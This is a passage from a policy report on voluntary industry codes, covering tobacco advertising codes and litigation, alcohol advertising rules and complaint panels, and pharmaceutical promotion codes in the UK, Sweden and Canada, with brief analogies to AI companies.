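India's Advertising Standards Council proposed a code that would have banned celebrity testimonials, models with cigarettes in their mouths, and advertisements that used a cigarette brand's imagery to sell another product. The institute rejected it and released its own code in January 1996. The government had withdrawn the bill by then, and parliament passed a comprehensive law only in 2003. Trade unions, tobacco growers and a series of unstable governments also held the law back, so the voluntary code explains only part of the delay.

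In Lebanon, industry representatives put the purpose of a code in writing. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* (Nakkash and Lee, 2009) quotes a 1995 letter in which a regional tobacco association proposed a code that companies could use as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government" if further legislation came up. In 2000, after the health minister had discussed an advertising ban with American officials, industry representatives planned a list of "reasonable concessions", preferably voluntary, that they hoped would "put the matter to bed" for many years. Lebanon still had no restrictions on direct tobacco advertising in 2009, though political instability had also paralysed its parliament.

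Some of the Lebanese interviewees also suspected a commercial motive. BAT and Philip Morris had told a former head of the national tobacco control programme that they wanted to stop advertising. A former president of the advertising association thought the market leaders simply wanted to stop newcomers from building rival brands. The voluntary code did not cover sponsorship or other products carrying the companies' brand names, and the two companies moved into both.

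Between 1999 and 2001, while WHO's member states were preparing a tobacco treaty, BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International worked together on a global voluntary code as an alternative. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008), in *Project Cerberus*, found that the companies had planned for an independent body to audit compliance. The code the companies announced in September 2001, the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards, had no such body.

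The same plan aimed to focus attention on preventing young people from smoking. Philip Morris was already running campaigns on that theme. According to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025), the company judged them by media coverage and the effect on its image, and never tested whether they reduced teenage smoking.

### Why the files are open

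Each side in an American lawsuit can make the other hand over relevant documents. Tobacco companies faced many lawsuits, and their documents are now in searchable public archives. Yadav and Glantz retrieved 1,982 documents from one archive and used 103. Nakkash and Lee reviewed 2,340 documents and checked their interpretation in 20 interviews.

The archives have revealed facts that nobody could have learned from a published code. In 1983 and 1986, the International Advertising Association published reports concluding that advertising bans had not significantly reduced smoking, and opponents of bans cited them at legislative hearings. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) uses company documents and court testimony to show that the tobacco company wrote them.

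The files also show why a company that expects lawsuits might keep its promises vague. In the early 1990s, tobacco companies drafted voluntary limits on pesticide residues. A legal assistant warned that failing to meet its own limits would put the industry "at great disadvantage" in litigation, according to *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations*. Philip Morris withdrew its support for fear of being held to the limits, and the companies suspended the work in 1993.

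Most industries' internal documents are still private. Outsiders saw the tobacco companies' incriminating memos only after the courts released them, so the lack of such a memo from an alcohol or AI company is weak evidence about its motives. Executives who remember the tobacco cases may also write less down. But it would be equally wrong to assume that every industry has such memos.

People can often infer much about intent without secret documents. Pontius concluded from public sources in 1966 that the code's main purpose was to influence the government measures then pending. He could see when the companies had announced the code, which of the FTC's demands it left out, and what they were asking Congress for at the same time. Those three things are usually visible in other industries too.

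### What replaced the codes

Congress dealt with broadcast advertising first. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* recounts that by July 1969 an industry spokesman was telling senators that cigarette companies would agree to end all radio and television advertising. Congress banned those ads in the act of that name.

In 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris and the three other major tobacco companies. The companies had to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years, which *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* calls the largest payment to the public by any industry. The agreement also banned cartoon characters from cigarette advertising and ended most outdoor advertising. Unlike the 1964 code, it gave the states the right to enforce its terms in court.

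The federal government brought its own case in 1999, under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, including about addiction, second-hand smoke and low-tar cigarettes, and were likely to continue. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009 and said that the companies had made false statements "with intent to deceive", as *Compromise or Capitulation?* reports.

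Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but litigation delayed the first advertisements for 11 years, until November 2017. Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, surveyed 3,484 people in early 2018. About 41% of adults, and half of smokers, said they had seen one. The television campaign still had months to run, so its final reach was probably wider, but an earlier government campaign had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months. A court remedy this slow can't protect the people whom the original claims misled.

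Outside the United States, the most important replacement was a treaty, the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The World Health Assembly adopted the treaty unanimously on 21 May 2003, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, exactly 22 years after the Assembly adopted the formula code as a recommendation. The treaty obliges its parties to prohibit tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship. *The FCTC dilemma on heated tobacco products* counts 181 parties, representing about 90% of the world's population.

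Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. This is a sharp break with the formula code, because WHO had consulted formula companies on successive drafts. Documents in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* show that the treaty alarmed all the major tobacco companies from the start, which none of the voluntary codes seems to have done.

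### Whether binding rules did better

American television offers the clearest comparison between the code and a total ban. Under the code, companies decided which programmes appealed to the young, and the administrator didn't check. The ban left companies nothing to interpret, and anyone with a television could spot a breach. Calfee wrote in 1985 that cigarettes had not been advertised on television or radio for a decade and a half.

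It is harder to show that binding rules reduced smoking. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* reports that the volume of cigarettes sold fell by 20% between 2008 and 2018, and links the industry's difficulties to the treaty and related laws. But governments were also raising taxes, banning smoking in public places and printing larger warnings, so the fall can't be attributed to advertising bans alone. Many countries have also been slow to act on the treaty. By 2014, the least developed countries had legislated only 45% of its recommended policies, compared with 70% in rich countries. Yadav and Glantz cite a WHO count showing that only 48 countries had complete advertising bans by 2018.

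Companies evade laws as well as codes. When American regulators restricted words such as "light", "mild" and, for certain brands, "natural", cigarette makers found substitutes. *A descriptive content analysis of greenwashing tactics used in US cigarette advertisements* (2026) cites advertisements with the phrase "earth-friendly" and pictures of leaves and farms. The American tobacco industry still spends an estimated $22.5 million a day on advertising, according to *Harmful Marketing*. Binding rules have stopped specific practices more reliably than the code did, but regulators have had to keep adding to them.

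### How far the lesson extends

Cigarettes kill an estimated 480,000 Americans a year when used as intended, so a code that greatly reduced this harm would have had to reduce sales. Companies in other industries do not always face this conflict so directly. A drug maker or an AI developer can sometimes make its product both safer and more valuable, and it may keep a promise to do so even if nobody enforces it. A forecast based on tobacco is therefore probably too pessimistic about how a typical voluntary code will perform.

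*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that other industries use tactics similar to the tobacco industry's, even if their products are less deadly, though those industries often say that tobacco is a special case. After the government threatened a costly rule in 1964, the tobacco industry adopted a cheaper code, Congress delayed the rule, and the industry then let the code's enforcement lapse. The same could happen in another industry, even one with a harmless product, as long as the rule would cost companies more than the code.

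We can't infer from tobacco alone how often this happens. It is one industry, and its files are open partly because its conduct was bad enough to attract so many lawsuits. The 1964 code is still a warning to anyone designing a better one, because its independent administrator, pre-vetting and fines gave little protection once the companies were free to remove them.

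## Alcohol: advertising codes and industry complaint panels

Alcohol companies kept a system for ruling on complaints about advertisements, while cigarette companies abandoned theirs. The alcohol codes restrict what an advertisement may show and what share of its audience may be under the legal drinking age. Researchers have measured compliance with both restrictions. In one of the most direct tests of the industry's complaint panels, they also submitted advertisements that outside reviewers had already judged to be in breach.

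### The American codes

As with tobacco, the codes followed threats of regulation. According to Noel, Lazzarini and colleagues (2017), in *Alcohol industry self-regulation*, a vice-president of the brewer Anheuser-Busch asked a congressional subcommittee in 1985 to accept "vigorous industry self-regulation" instead of an advertising ban. He and the heads of two trade associations testified that advertising had no effect on young people, but also explained how their codes protected children.

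In 1996 the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS) ended a voluntary ban on broadcast advertising that had covered radio since 1936 and television since 1948. President Clinton called for an investigation, and a congressman introduced bills to restrict alcohol advertising. DISCUS then revised its code, replacing a clear ban with 26 provisions that required interpretation.

DISCUS, the Beer Institute and the Wine Institute now write the main American codes. The Brewers Association, a smaller group, has similar rules. Its *BA Advertising Code Overview* (2017) prohibits promoting underage drinking and claiming that people cannot solve their problems without beer. The effect of such codes depends heavily on whose reaction is used to judge an advertisement. The Beer Institute tells brewers to take the perspective of a reasonable adult, although several of its rules exist to protect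 teenagers. The drinks company Diageo bars its own advertisements only if they appeal "primarily" to the young, so one that appeals equally to teenagers and adults can pass.

The placement rule allows companies to advertise only where they expect at least a set percentage of the audience to be 21 or over. The FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014) records a minimum of 50% in the 1990s, 70% from 2004 and 71.6% from 2011, which was the adult share of the population in the latest census at the time. The Beer Institute (2022) later raised its minimum to 73.6%, and its *The Ad Code* now gives 73.8%. Brewers audit their own placements afterwards. Under the Beer Institute's *2015 Beer Ad Code Brochure* (2015), a brewer that finds a placement fell below the minimum has to take steps to prevent another, but pays no fine.

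Each association also has a panel for complaints. The FTC described them as they stood in 2012:

| Association | Who decides | Complaints the panel considered, 2009–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| DISCUS | At least five senior representatives of member companies, with outside advisers to break a tie | 20 |
| Beer Institute | Three people from outside the industry, after the brewer has replied and failed to satisfy the complainant | 1 |
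| Wine Institute | Three of the association's officers, with an independent reviewer if the losing company wants one | 0 |

### The Australian scheme

Australia's alcohol industry runs the Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code (ABAC) scheme. *Developing an alternative alcohol advertising complaint review system* (Pierce, Stafford and Daube, 2017) describes how it worked at the time. Associations of brewers, distillers and winemakers paid for the scheme, supplied its three directors and held most seats on its management committee. Two health academics sat on the panel that ruled on complaints, but the panel could not enforce its decisions and nobody monitored advertising for breaches. A government health agency had raised the lack of penalties in 2012, according to *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*.

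The ABAC code covered the content of alcohol advertisements and left their placement to other industries. The commercial broadcasters' code kept the advertisements off television until 8.30 pm, apart from three hours around midday on weekdays. It also allowed them during sport at weekends and on public holidays, when many children are watching.

### How often advertisements break the content rules

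Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017), in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, reviewed 96 publications from around the world. Nineteen of them compared advertisements with a specific code, and all 19 found breaches. Five of these studies used advertisements that the researchers already suspected and reported a breach rate of 100%, which says nothing about how common breaches are. Another 12 took a random sample or examined every advertisement in a set:

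| Medium | Share of advertisements in breach |
|---|---|
| Television | 12.3% to 86% |
| Magazines | 0% to 52% |
| Digital media (one study) | 74.1% |

These ranges are so wide that they must partly reflect how researchers read the codes. One Australian study put the rate in magazines at 52%, and another, published a year later, put it at 4.2%. Under a model code that the industry promotes internationally, advertisements should not "suggest" that alcohol can enhance sporting ability. A company can read this as forbidding only an explicit claim, while a health researcher may object to any picture of a beer beside a winning athlete.

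The measured violation rate also depends on the scoring method. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Beer industry’s self-regulation ineffective at preventing advertising code violations* (2013) summarises a study of advertisements shown during American college basketball tournaments from 1999 to 2008. Health experts rated the advertisements against two versions of the Beer Institute's code. Between 35% and 74% were in breach, depending on the version and how the researchers combined the ratings. Broadcasters showed the offending advertisements more often than the others.

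Noel and colleagues also graded the methods of the 44 studies of advertising content in their review. Only a quarter used a validated rating instrument, and 27% reported how closely their raters agreed, so the exact percentages are not reliable. But even by the lowest television figure, one advertisement in eight broke a code the industry had written. Three American magazine studies found violation rates of about 4% or less, so companies evidently can follow the rules, at least in print.

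### What the panels do with complaints

Noel and Babor, in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?*, collected the studies in which researchers or campaigners had advertisements rated first and then complained about the ones in breach:

| Where and when | Who had judged the advertisements | What the researchers submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
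| Australia, 1986–87 | Members of the public | 16 advertisements | All but one complaint rejected |
| Australia, 1998–99 | University students | 11 complaints | Apparently no reply |
| Australia, 2004–05 | An expert panel | 14 advertisements | None upheld |
| Five European countries | Panels of young people | 47 complaints about appeal to the young | 5 upheld |

The Australian complaints went to the advertising industry's general standards board and its predecessor, not to ABAC.

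A panel may be right to reject such a complaint, since the outside judges may have read the code too strictly. But the judges would have to have been wrong almost every time to justify the panels' overall record. Panels do sometimes uphold complaints. The Danish system upheld 37 of the 59 that a Danish campaign group filed between 2000 and 2005.

Some evidence suggests that panels favour their colleagues. The Marin Institute, an American campaign group, examined 78 complaints to DISCUS from 2004 to 2007. The panel was three times more likely to find a breach when the advertiser had no representative on it. Complaints from within the industry were 12.7 times more likely to succeed than complaints from outsiders, though competitors probably know the code better and may choose stronger cases. In later figures from the FTC, DISCUS found breaches in three of eight complaints about its members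 and in 10 of 12 about non-members. These numbers are small, and members may simply behave better.

Most breaches never reach a panel. The European Forum for Responsible Drinking, an industry-backed body, found that 249 alcohol advertisements broadcast in 15 countries in 2006 had broken a national law or an industry code. Only 50 drew a complaint, and panels upheld 15 complaints. About 6% of the breaches therefore led to an adverse ruling.

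The penalties were also small. Noel and Babor found no case in which a company had faced any penalty for a breach beyond withdrawing the advertisement. Italy's system allowed fines, but observers considered them either absurdly low or too high to impose. Bad publicity was therefore the main deterrent.

### The Alcohol Advertising Review Board

In March 2012 two health organisations in Western Australia, the McCusker Centre for Action on Alcohol and Youth and the state's Cancer Council, set up the Alcohol Advertising Review Board as a rival to the official scheme. The board accepted complaints about alcohol advertising from anyone. It took its content rules from existing codes in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and Canada, which made it harder for companies to call them unreasonable, and added rules on placement and sponsorship.

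The board sends each complaint to three members of a pool of more than 100 unpaid reviewers, who include doctors, lawyers, teachers and marketing specialists. Reviewers may not work for the alcohol industry or take its money. The advertiser has seven working days to respond, and the three decide by majority vote. The large multinational companies declined to take part.

| | Review Board, March 2012 to March 2016 | ABAC, 2012 to 2015 |
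|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 768 | 507 |
| Rulings | 509 | 128 |
| Rulings that upheld a complaint at least in part | 483 (95%) | 26 (20%) |

The difference is very large, but it doesn't measure ABAC's bias. The board heard different complaints under a broader code, and its own organisers could submit complaints. It also existed to make the case for legislation, and Australia's advertisers called it a "PR stunt", according to a trade-press headline. Upholding 95% of complaints doesn't make a panel more obviously neutral than rejecting 80% would. A fair comparison would have both panels judge the same advertisements under the same code.

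Neither body could punish anyone, so the board relied on publicity. Pierce and colleagues report that companies, including some that refused to take part, removed or changed advertisements many times after hearing from it. The board, which had one full-time employee, also called on governments to take alcohol advertising off public transport, an issue the ABAC code did not cover. South Australia announced that it would remove the advertising from mid-2017, and the new government of Western Australia made a similar commitment. Both cited the board's evidence or recommendations. Pierce and her colleagues work for the organisations behind the board, and the governments might have acted anyway, but the board had helped to raise the issue.

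### How a stricter rule can allow more young viewers

The placement rule limits the underage percentage of each audience. The number of young people who see alcohol advertising also depends on how many advertisements companies run and how large the audiences are:

young exposures = the sum, over all placements, of (audience × underage share)

Suppose a brewer must keep the underage share of every audience at or below 30%. In this invented example, the brewer drops its one offending programme in the second year and buys more advertisements on popular shows:

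| Year | Placements | Audience of each | Underage share | Young exposures | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,000,000 | 15% | 1,350,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 25% | 5,000,000 | Yes |

Compliance rises from 90% to 100%, while young exposures rise from 1.43 million to 5 million.

For its 2014 report, the FTC ordered 14 large alcohol companies to hand over audience data for every advertisement they had placed in the first half of 2011. The rule then in force required adults to make up at least 70% of the audience. The placements that met it made up 93.1% of the total and accounted for 97.3% of all exposures. Compliance had been almost the same in 2005, at 92.5%. Yet Jernigan, Ross and colleagues (2013), in *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television*, report that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising on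 American television rose by 71% between 2001 and 2009, a period in which the industry tightened its rule. They attribute the increase largely to cable television and especially to spirits companies, which had not advertised on air until 1996.

Most youth exposure to alcohol advertising on television came from advertisements that followed the placement rule. Noel and colleagues cite a count of 131.5 billion youth exposures from 2005 to 2012, of which 15.2 billion came from advertisements that broke the rule. Perfect compliance would have removed only about 12% of the total, even if companies had not replaced those advertisements with others.

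The rule is loose because its threshold is based on the age make-up of the whole population, including small children, who seldom watch programmes for adults. So a show can attract more than its share of teenagers and still pass. When the industry raised the adult minimum from 70% to 71.6%, the FTC calculated that companies would have had to move only about 1.7% of their placements. But companies did better than the rule required, with adults making up 85.4% of their combined audience in 2011.

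National averages also hide local breaches. Jernigan and colleagues examined 40 programmes in 25 local television markets in 2010, and 23.7% of the alcohol advertisements had an underage audience above the 30% limit. They chose programmes popular with young people, so the figure doesn't apply to television generally. Removing the advertisements above the limit would have cut youth exposure on these programmes by a third. A 15% limit, which an expert committee proposed in 2003, would have cut it by 54%.

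### Outside monitoring since the FTC report

Compliance on cable television later improved. Abt Global's *Youth Exposed Hundreds of Millions of Times To Noncompliant Alcohol Ads* (2020) counted nearly 27 billion youth exposures from 2017 to 2019, of which about 2% broke the rule. *Too young to pour* reports a similar non-compliant share, 2.3%, but counts 28.5 billion exposures in 2017 and 2018 alone, so the total is uncertain. In both counts, about 98% of the exposure came from advertisements that the code allowed.

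Outside researchers probably contributed to the improvement. With support from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, they published regular reports such as *Alcohol Advertising Compliance on Cable Television, April-June (Q2) 2017* (Ross, Henehan and colleagues, 2018). They had also worked out criteria for a "no-buy" list of programmes that companies should avoid because advertisements shown on them had repeatedly broken the rule. According to CADCA's *CAMY Releases Report Finding Youth Exposed to ‘Staggering’ Number of Alcohol Ads* (2016), such a list would have prevented almost all the non-compliant exposure between 2005 and 2012.

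*Evaluation of Monitoring Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Cable Television* found that non-compliant exposure during the monitoring period, 2016 to 2019, fell 77.3% below the earlier trend. It fell by 82.4% on programmes that the reports had highlighted and by 52.7% on others, which suggests that naming the programmes helped. Total youth exposure fell by only 27.0%. Most of that fall came from advertisements that complied with the rule, and adults saw fewer advertisements too, so shrinking cable audiences may explain much of it. *Harmful Marketing* cites a study that found non-compliant placements became more frequent between 2013 and 2018, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the increase came early in that period.

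The cable figures don't cover social media. Alcohol companies ask visitors to their websites for a date of birth, and one company told the FTC that this turned away about 38% of its visitors. But in surveys, up to half of teenagers admit to lying about their age online. The beer code now also directs brewers to monitor what paid influencers post about their brands, according to Brewbound's *BI Updates Advertising Code, Including Social Media Content Compliance Language*.

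### The industry's case

The companies argue that their codes deal with bad advertisements faster and more cheaply than a regulator could. The FTC largely agrees and supports self-regulation of alcohol marketing for this reason. American courts protect truthful advertising as free speech, so a government that restricts it has to prove that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A voluntary code can therefore ban things that a law perhaps could not. DISCUS can also point out that every member it found in breach between 2009 and 2012 agreed to act, as did 90% of the non-members.

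Little evidence supports the claim about speed. A complaint about beer goes to the brewer first, and the complainant has to confirm it more than once before the panel will rule. Noel and Babor point out that the campaign may have ended by then. DISCUS seems to have recognised the problem, since its *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) includes a "rapid action" procedure.

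The codes cost the government little, partly because others pay to find the breaches. Campaigners prepare complaints, and public money funded the cable reports. FTC staff reviewed the 2011 data themselves and contacted companies whose brands fell below 90% compliance in a particular medium. They could do this because the FTC has the legal power to demand the data.

Complaints to DISCUS led companies to withdraw 15 advertisements between 2008 and 2015. The 14 companies in the FTC's study spent $3.45 billion on marketing in 2011 alone. The television studies make it hard to believe that withdrawals were few because the industry rarely breaks its code.

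Pre-vetting catches far more advertisements than complaints do. In 1998, Canadian reviewers checked 5,200 alcohol advertisements before release under a voluntary scheme. They rejected 12% and demanded changes to another 44%, about 2,900 in total. Some of those changes may have been as trivial as the new soundtrack on the Camel commercial, but Noel and Babor think pre-vetting combined with complaints probably works better than complaints alone.

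Public Health Scotland's *Rapid review of evidence about alcohol marketing and advertising* (2025) concludes that voluntary self-regulation does not reduce exposure or protect vulnerable people. This finding rests mainly on the 2017 review by Noel and colleagues, so it is less of an update than the report's date suggests. The report also finds good evidence that alcohol marketing increases drinking, especially among young people, but weaker evidence that legal restrictions reduce it. Norway's near-total advertising ban of 1975 was followed by a lasting 7% fall in alcohol sales, but a systematic review covering 45 countries or regions found the evidence too uncertain to say whether bans work.

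Companies can obey a law, as they can a voluntary code, while people still see alcohol marketing. An audit of nine New Zealand supermarkets found that they generally obeyed a law on displaying alcohol. In a separate study, cameras worn by children recorded alcohol marketing on every supermarket visit, both before and after the law took effect. Ireland's simpler restrictions reduced the alcohol advertising people noticed. After Ireland banned alcohol advertising in cinemas and on parts of its public transport, awareness of it in both places fell relative to Northern Ireland, which had no such ban.

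## Medicines: the UK code and its comparison with Sweden and Canada

Britain's code on promoting prescription medicines is the strongest of the four health codes. The body that enforces it publishes a report on every completed case. Independent members outnumber drug company executives when it hears an appeal, and a government regulator can step in if a company refuses to cooperate. Even so, between 2004 and 2021 the enforcement body found breaches in more than one case a week on average.

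The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the trade association, wrote the first version of the UK code in 1958. The code requires claims about a medicine to be accurate, balanced and backed by evidence. Companies may not advertise prescription medicines to the public or offer health professionals gifts for prescribing them. The law also restricts how companies promote medicines, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the government regulator, has handed much of the policing to the industry. The ABPI set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) in 1993 to do this work.

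### From complaint to suspension

PMCPA's *Annual Report 2024* describes how a case proceeds:

1. Anyone can complain, anonymously if they wish. A company that objects to a rival's promotion must first try to settle the matter with the rival.
2. A case preparation manager asks the accused company to respond and decides whether it has a case to answer. The manager may not then sit on the panel that hears the case.
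3. At least two members of the panel, most of whom work for the PMCPA, rule on each allegation. The complainant has to show that a breach is more likely than not.
4. Either side can appeal to a board that has an independent lawyer as its chair, up to eight other independent members and up to eight senior executives from drug companies. Independent members must be in the majority for every case.
5. A company in breach promises in writing to stop and to take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. It also pays a charge for each allegation that the panel upheld. In 2015 this was about €3,600, or €13,200 if the company had appealed and lost.
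6. The PMCPA publishes a report. If the company broke Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, the PMCPA also advertises the case in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press, partly at the company's expense.
7. In the worst cases the appeal board can order an audit or a corrective statement, make the company recover its material, or reprimand it publicly. It can also report the company to the ABPI's own board, which can suspend or expel it.

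If a drug company rejects the PMCPA's jurisdiction, the PMCPA passes the complaint to the MHRA. The MHRA also vets some advertising before publication. In 2015 it told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Pharmaceutical companies often violate drug advertising codes, study finds*) that it checked advertising for about 50 products a year, chosen by risk, and that this had reduced serious violations.

The appeal board rarely goes beyond charges and publicity. Complaints received from 2021 to 2023 led to 356 cases, 246 of which ended in at least one breach ruling. Only one case led to any of the seventh-step sanctions, and one other led to a milder administrative measure.

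In the same three years, companies appealed in 26 cases and won at least partly in 20, while complainants won partly in four of their 11 appeals. The difference is weak evidence of bias, because companies accept most rulings against them and presumably appeal the ones they have the best chance of overturning.

### Who finds the breaches

*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) compared the British system with Sweden's, using data on complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012. Two of the researchers coded the figures independently.

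| | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, including cases the bodies opened themselves | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Serious cases, as a share of those in breach | 100 (17%) | 101 (19%) |
| Complaints from drug companies | 243 | 255 |
| Complaints from health professionals | 370 | 68 |
| Complaints from the government regulator | 7 | 99 |
| Cases from active monitoring | 2 | 430 |

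The totals are almost the same, but the two countries found their cases in very different ways. Sweden's trade association appoints a physician as examiner, and companies must send the examiner copies of their printed advertisements, mailings, internet advertisements and films. In Britain companies send material only when the PMCPA asks for it. The British code also calls for active monitoring, and the PMCPA has been responsible for routine checks since 2005 under an agreement with the MHRA. Yet it opened only two cases this way in nine years. It dealt with another 25 advertisements informally between 2006 and 2012, none of them after 2009.

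Monitoring produced 44% of Sweden's serious cases, so it found more than technical slips, but it found mostly breaches that an examiner can see on paper. None of the serious Swedish cases concerned gifts, hospitality or sponsorship for health professionals. In Britain, 15% of serious cases involved the rules on sales representatives and 17% involved the rules on meetings, hospitality and sponsorship. British doctors complained far more often than Swedish ones, and 45 British complaints came from current or former employees of drug companies. Sweden had none from employees, perhaps because its procedure does not usually let complainants stay anonymous. A code that relied only on monitoring or only on complaints would miss many of the breaches that the other method finds.

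Active monitoring can miss many violations. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* checked 124 antidepressant advertisements from Swedish medical journals. The industry's bodies had found 23 violations in them, and the independent check found another 24, according to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, the Canadian study. The Canadian study uses this gap to show the weakness of relying on complaints, but the gap also reflects on active monitoring, because Sweden's examiner also looks for breaches without waiting for a complaint.

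### Competitors as monitors

Canada relies heavily on companies to report each other. It has two codes, one written by the trade association Innovative Medicines Canada and the other by the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board, whose members come from industry, publishing, medicine and patient and consumer groups. The Canadian study counted 47 complaints under the two codes from 2012 to 2021, and competitors made 40 of them. None of the six complaints under the trade association's code succeeded. The other 41 complaints contained 114 allegations, and the advisory board upheld 81 of them. None of those 41 complaints came from the board's own monitoring of journals and the internet.

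A low number of complaints doesn't necessarily mean the code is failing. The advisory board checks promotional material before companies use it, and in 2021 it received 10,546 submissions. Only 12 of the complaints concerned material it had already approved, so these checks may well have prevented many others. The board's count also excludes complaints that the two sides settled between themselves.

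Competitors make good monitors in some ways. They know the medical evidence, follow each other's marketing closely, and lose sales when a rival exaggerates. If a company claims without good evidence that its cholesterol drug works better than rival drugs, the makers of those drugs have a strong reason to complain.

Companies have no such reason to complain when a breach helps the whole industry. Suppose every maker of a cholesterol drug describes its approved uses too broadly, or puts the serious side effects in small print. Doctors may then prescribe more of all these drugs, and a company that complained would invite scrutiny of its own advertisements. The Canadian study argues that self-regulation mainly serves to keep competition between companies fair. Its figures fit this explanation, although doctors and patients may also complain less because they don't know the code.

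Competitors also can't see what a sales representative tells a doctor in private. In one study, doctors in Vancouver and Montreal filled in questionnaires after these visits. Representatives gave no safety information in almost two-thirds of the visits and mentioned unapproved uses in 13%, even though the trade association's code requires them to give complete and accurate information. Only a doctor or an employee could have reported most of this, but none of the 47 complaints came from inside a company.

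In Britain, open complaints between companies have almost disappeared. They averaged 27 a year in Zetterqvist and colleagues' data, but the PMCPA took forward only two such complaints received in 2023 and five received in 2024. One deterrent is that a company whose complaint fails has to pay the charge itself. Some companies may settle disputes privately, and some of their employees may describe themselves as something else when they complain. In 2024, people who called themselves health professionals brought 85 of the 121 cases that went forward, and the PMCPA confirmed the profession of only two of them.

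### Small charges and repeat offenders

From 2009 to 2012, British companies together paid an average of €765,000 a year in charges and related costs, and Swedish companies paid €447,000. The money goes towards running the system. According to Zetterqvist and colleagues, the payments came to about €5 for every €100,000 of estimated medicine sales in Britain and €14 in Sweden. This puts F in the deterrence condition close to zero, so nearly all of the deterrent has to come from reputation.

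The PMCPA regards bad publicity as its most important sanction, but companies' records suggest that it isn't enough to deter many of them. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) reviews British rulings on companies that promoted medicines for unapproved uses. According to the Canadian study, 19 of the 41 companies in breach over ten years had broken the rules on such promotion more than once.

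*Patterns of company misconduct, recidivism, and complaint resolution delays* (Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski, 2024) examined 1,776 complaints made in Britain from 2004 to 2021. The PMCPA found breaches in 1,139 cases, involving 159 companies. It sanctioned 63 of these companies in only one year, 20 in at least nine of the 18 years, and ten of those in 14 or more, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Delayed rulings on drug company marketing code breaches ‘untenable’ for patient health*. Large companies promote more products and so have more chances to break the code. This probably explains part of the pattern, but it doesn't excuse a company that has promised after each breach to avoid another.

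About a fifth of the cases in breach included a Clause 2 ruling. According to a University of Bath summary, there were around 11 such rulings a year on average from 2004 to 2018, then 25 in 2019, 30 in 2020 and 23 in 2021. Complaints also rose sharply after 2018, so the increase in rulings may not mean that companies behaved worse. The PMCPA's later figures show a decline, to 17 rulings on complaints received in 2022 and 16 on those received in 2023.

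### Waiting for a ruling

The same study found that cases were taking much longer. Complaints made in 2020 and 2021 took almost seven and nine months on average, compared with about three months in 2004. The delays then grew worse, as newer figures from the PMCPA's chief executive, Fell (2026), in *2025 Annual Report*, show:

| Year of complaint | Average time to complete a case |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 11.8 weeks |
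| 2021 | 38.4 weeks |
| 2022 | 53.0 weeks |
| 2023 | 60.4 weeks |
| 2024 | 52.2 weeks |
| 2025, completed cases only | 33.8 weeks |

The last figure will rise, because the slowest 23 of the 100 complaints from 2025 were still open in June 2026. But the improvement seems real. The PMCPA issued 161 rulings in 2025, up from 104 the year before. The number of cases waiting for an initial decision or a panel ruling fell from 155 at the start of 2025 to 65 in mid-2026.

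A marketing campaign can easily finish within a year, and an AI company may have replaced the model in question by then. The PMCPA's panel can suspend material while a serious case is pending, but it did not do so for any complaint received from 2021 to 2024. Sweden's rule is stricter, requiring a company to comply with the examiner's decision at once, even if it appeals.

Fell blames the delays on the growing number of complaints and their complexity. The PMCPA has hired more panel members, and in October 2024 it introduced a shorter procedure for minor cases, in which neither side can appeal. A company can use this procedure only if it accepts the breach, promises to stop and confirms that it has found no wider problem in its systems.

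In August 2026 the PMCPA opened a consultation on further changes to its procedure, as The Pharma Letter's *PMCPA consults on constitution and procedure changes* (2026) reported. It closed on 21 September. According to the PMCPA, the appeal board and the ABPI's board must agree the final proposals before the ABPI's members vote on them at a general meeting. The PMCPA plans to do most of the work of revising the code itself in 2027. Drug companies therefore still control the rules that bind them, as cigarette makers did in the 1960s. But the MHRA could take back enforcement if the companies weakened their code too far, whereas nobody was prepared to enforce the cigarette code.

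### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

The best-known recent case shows what the system can do to a large company and how long it takes. In February 2020 the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk agreed to sponsor a British training company's courses on running a weight-loss service. The contract was worth up to £350,500 and was meant to cover 13,000 health professionals.

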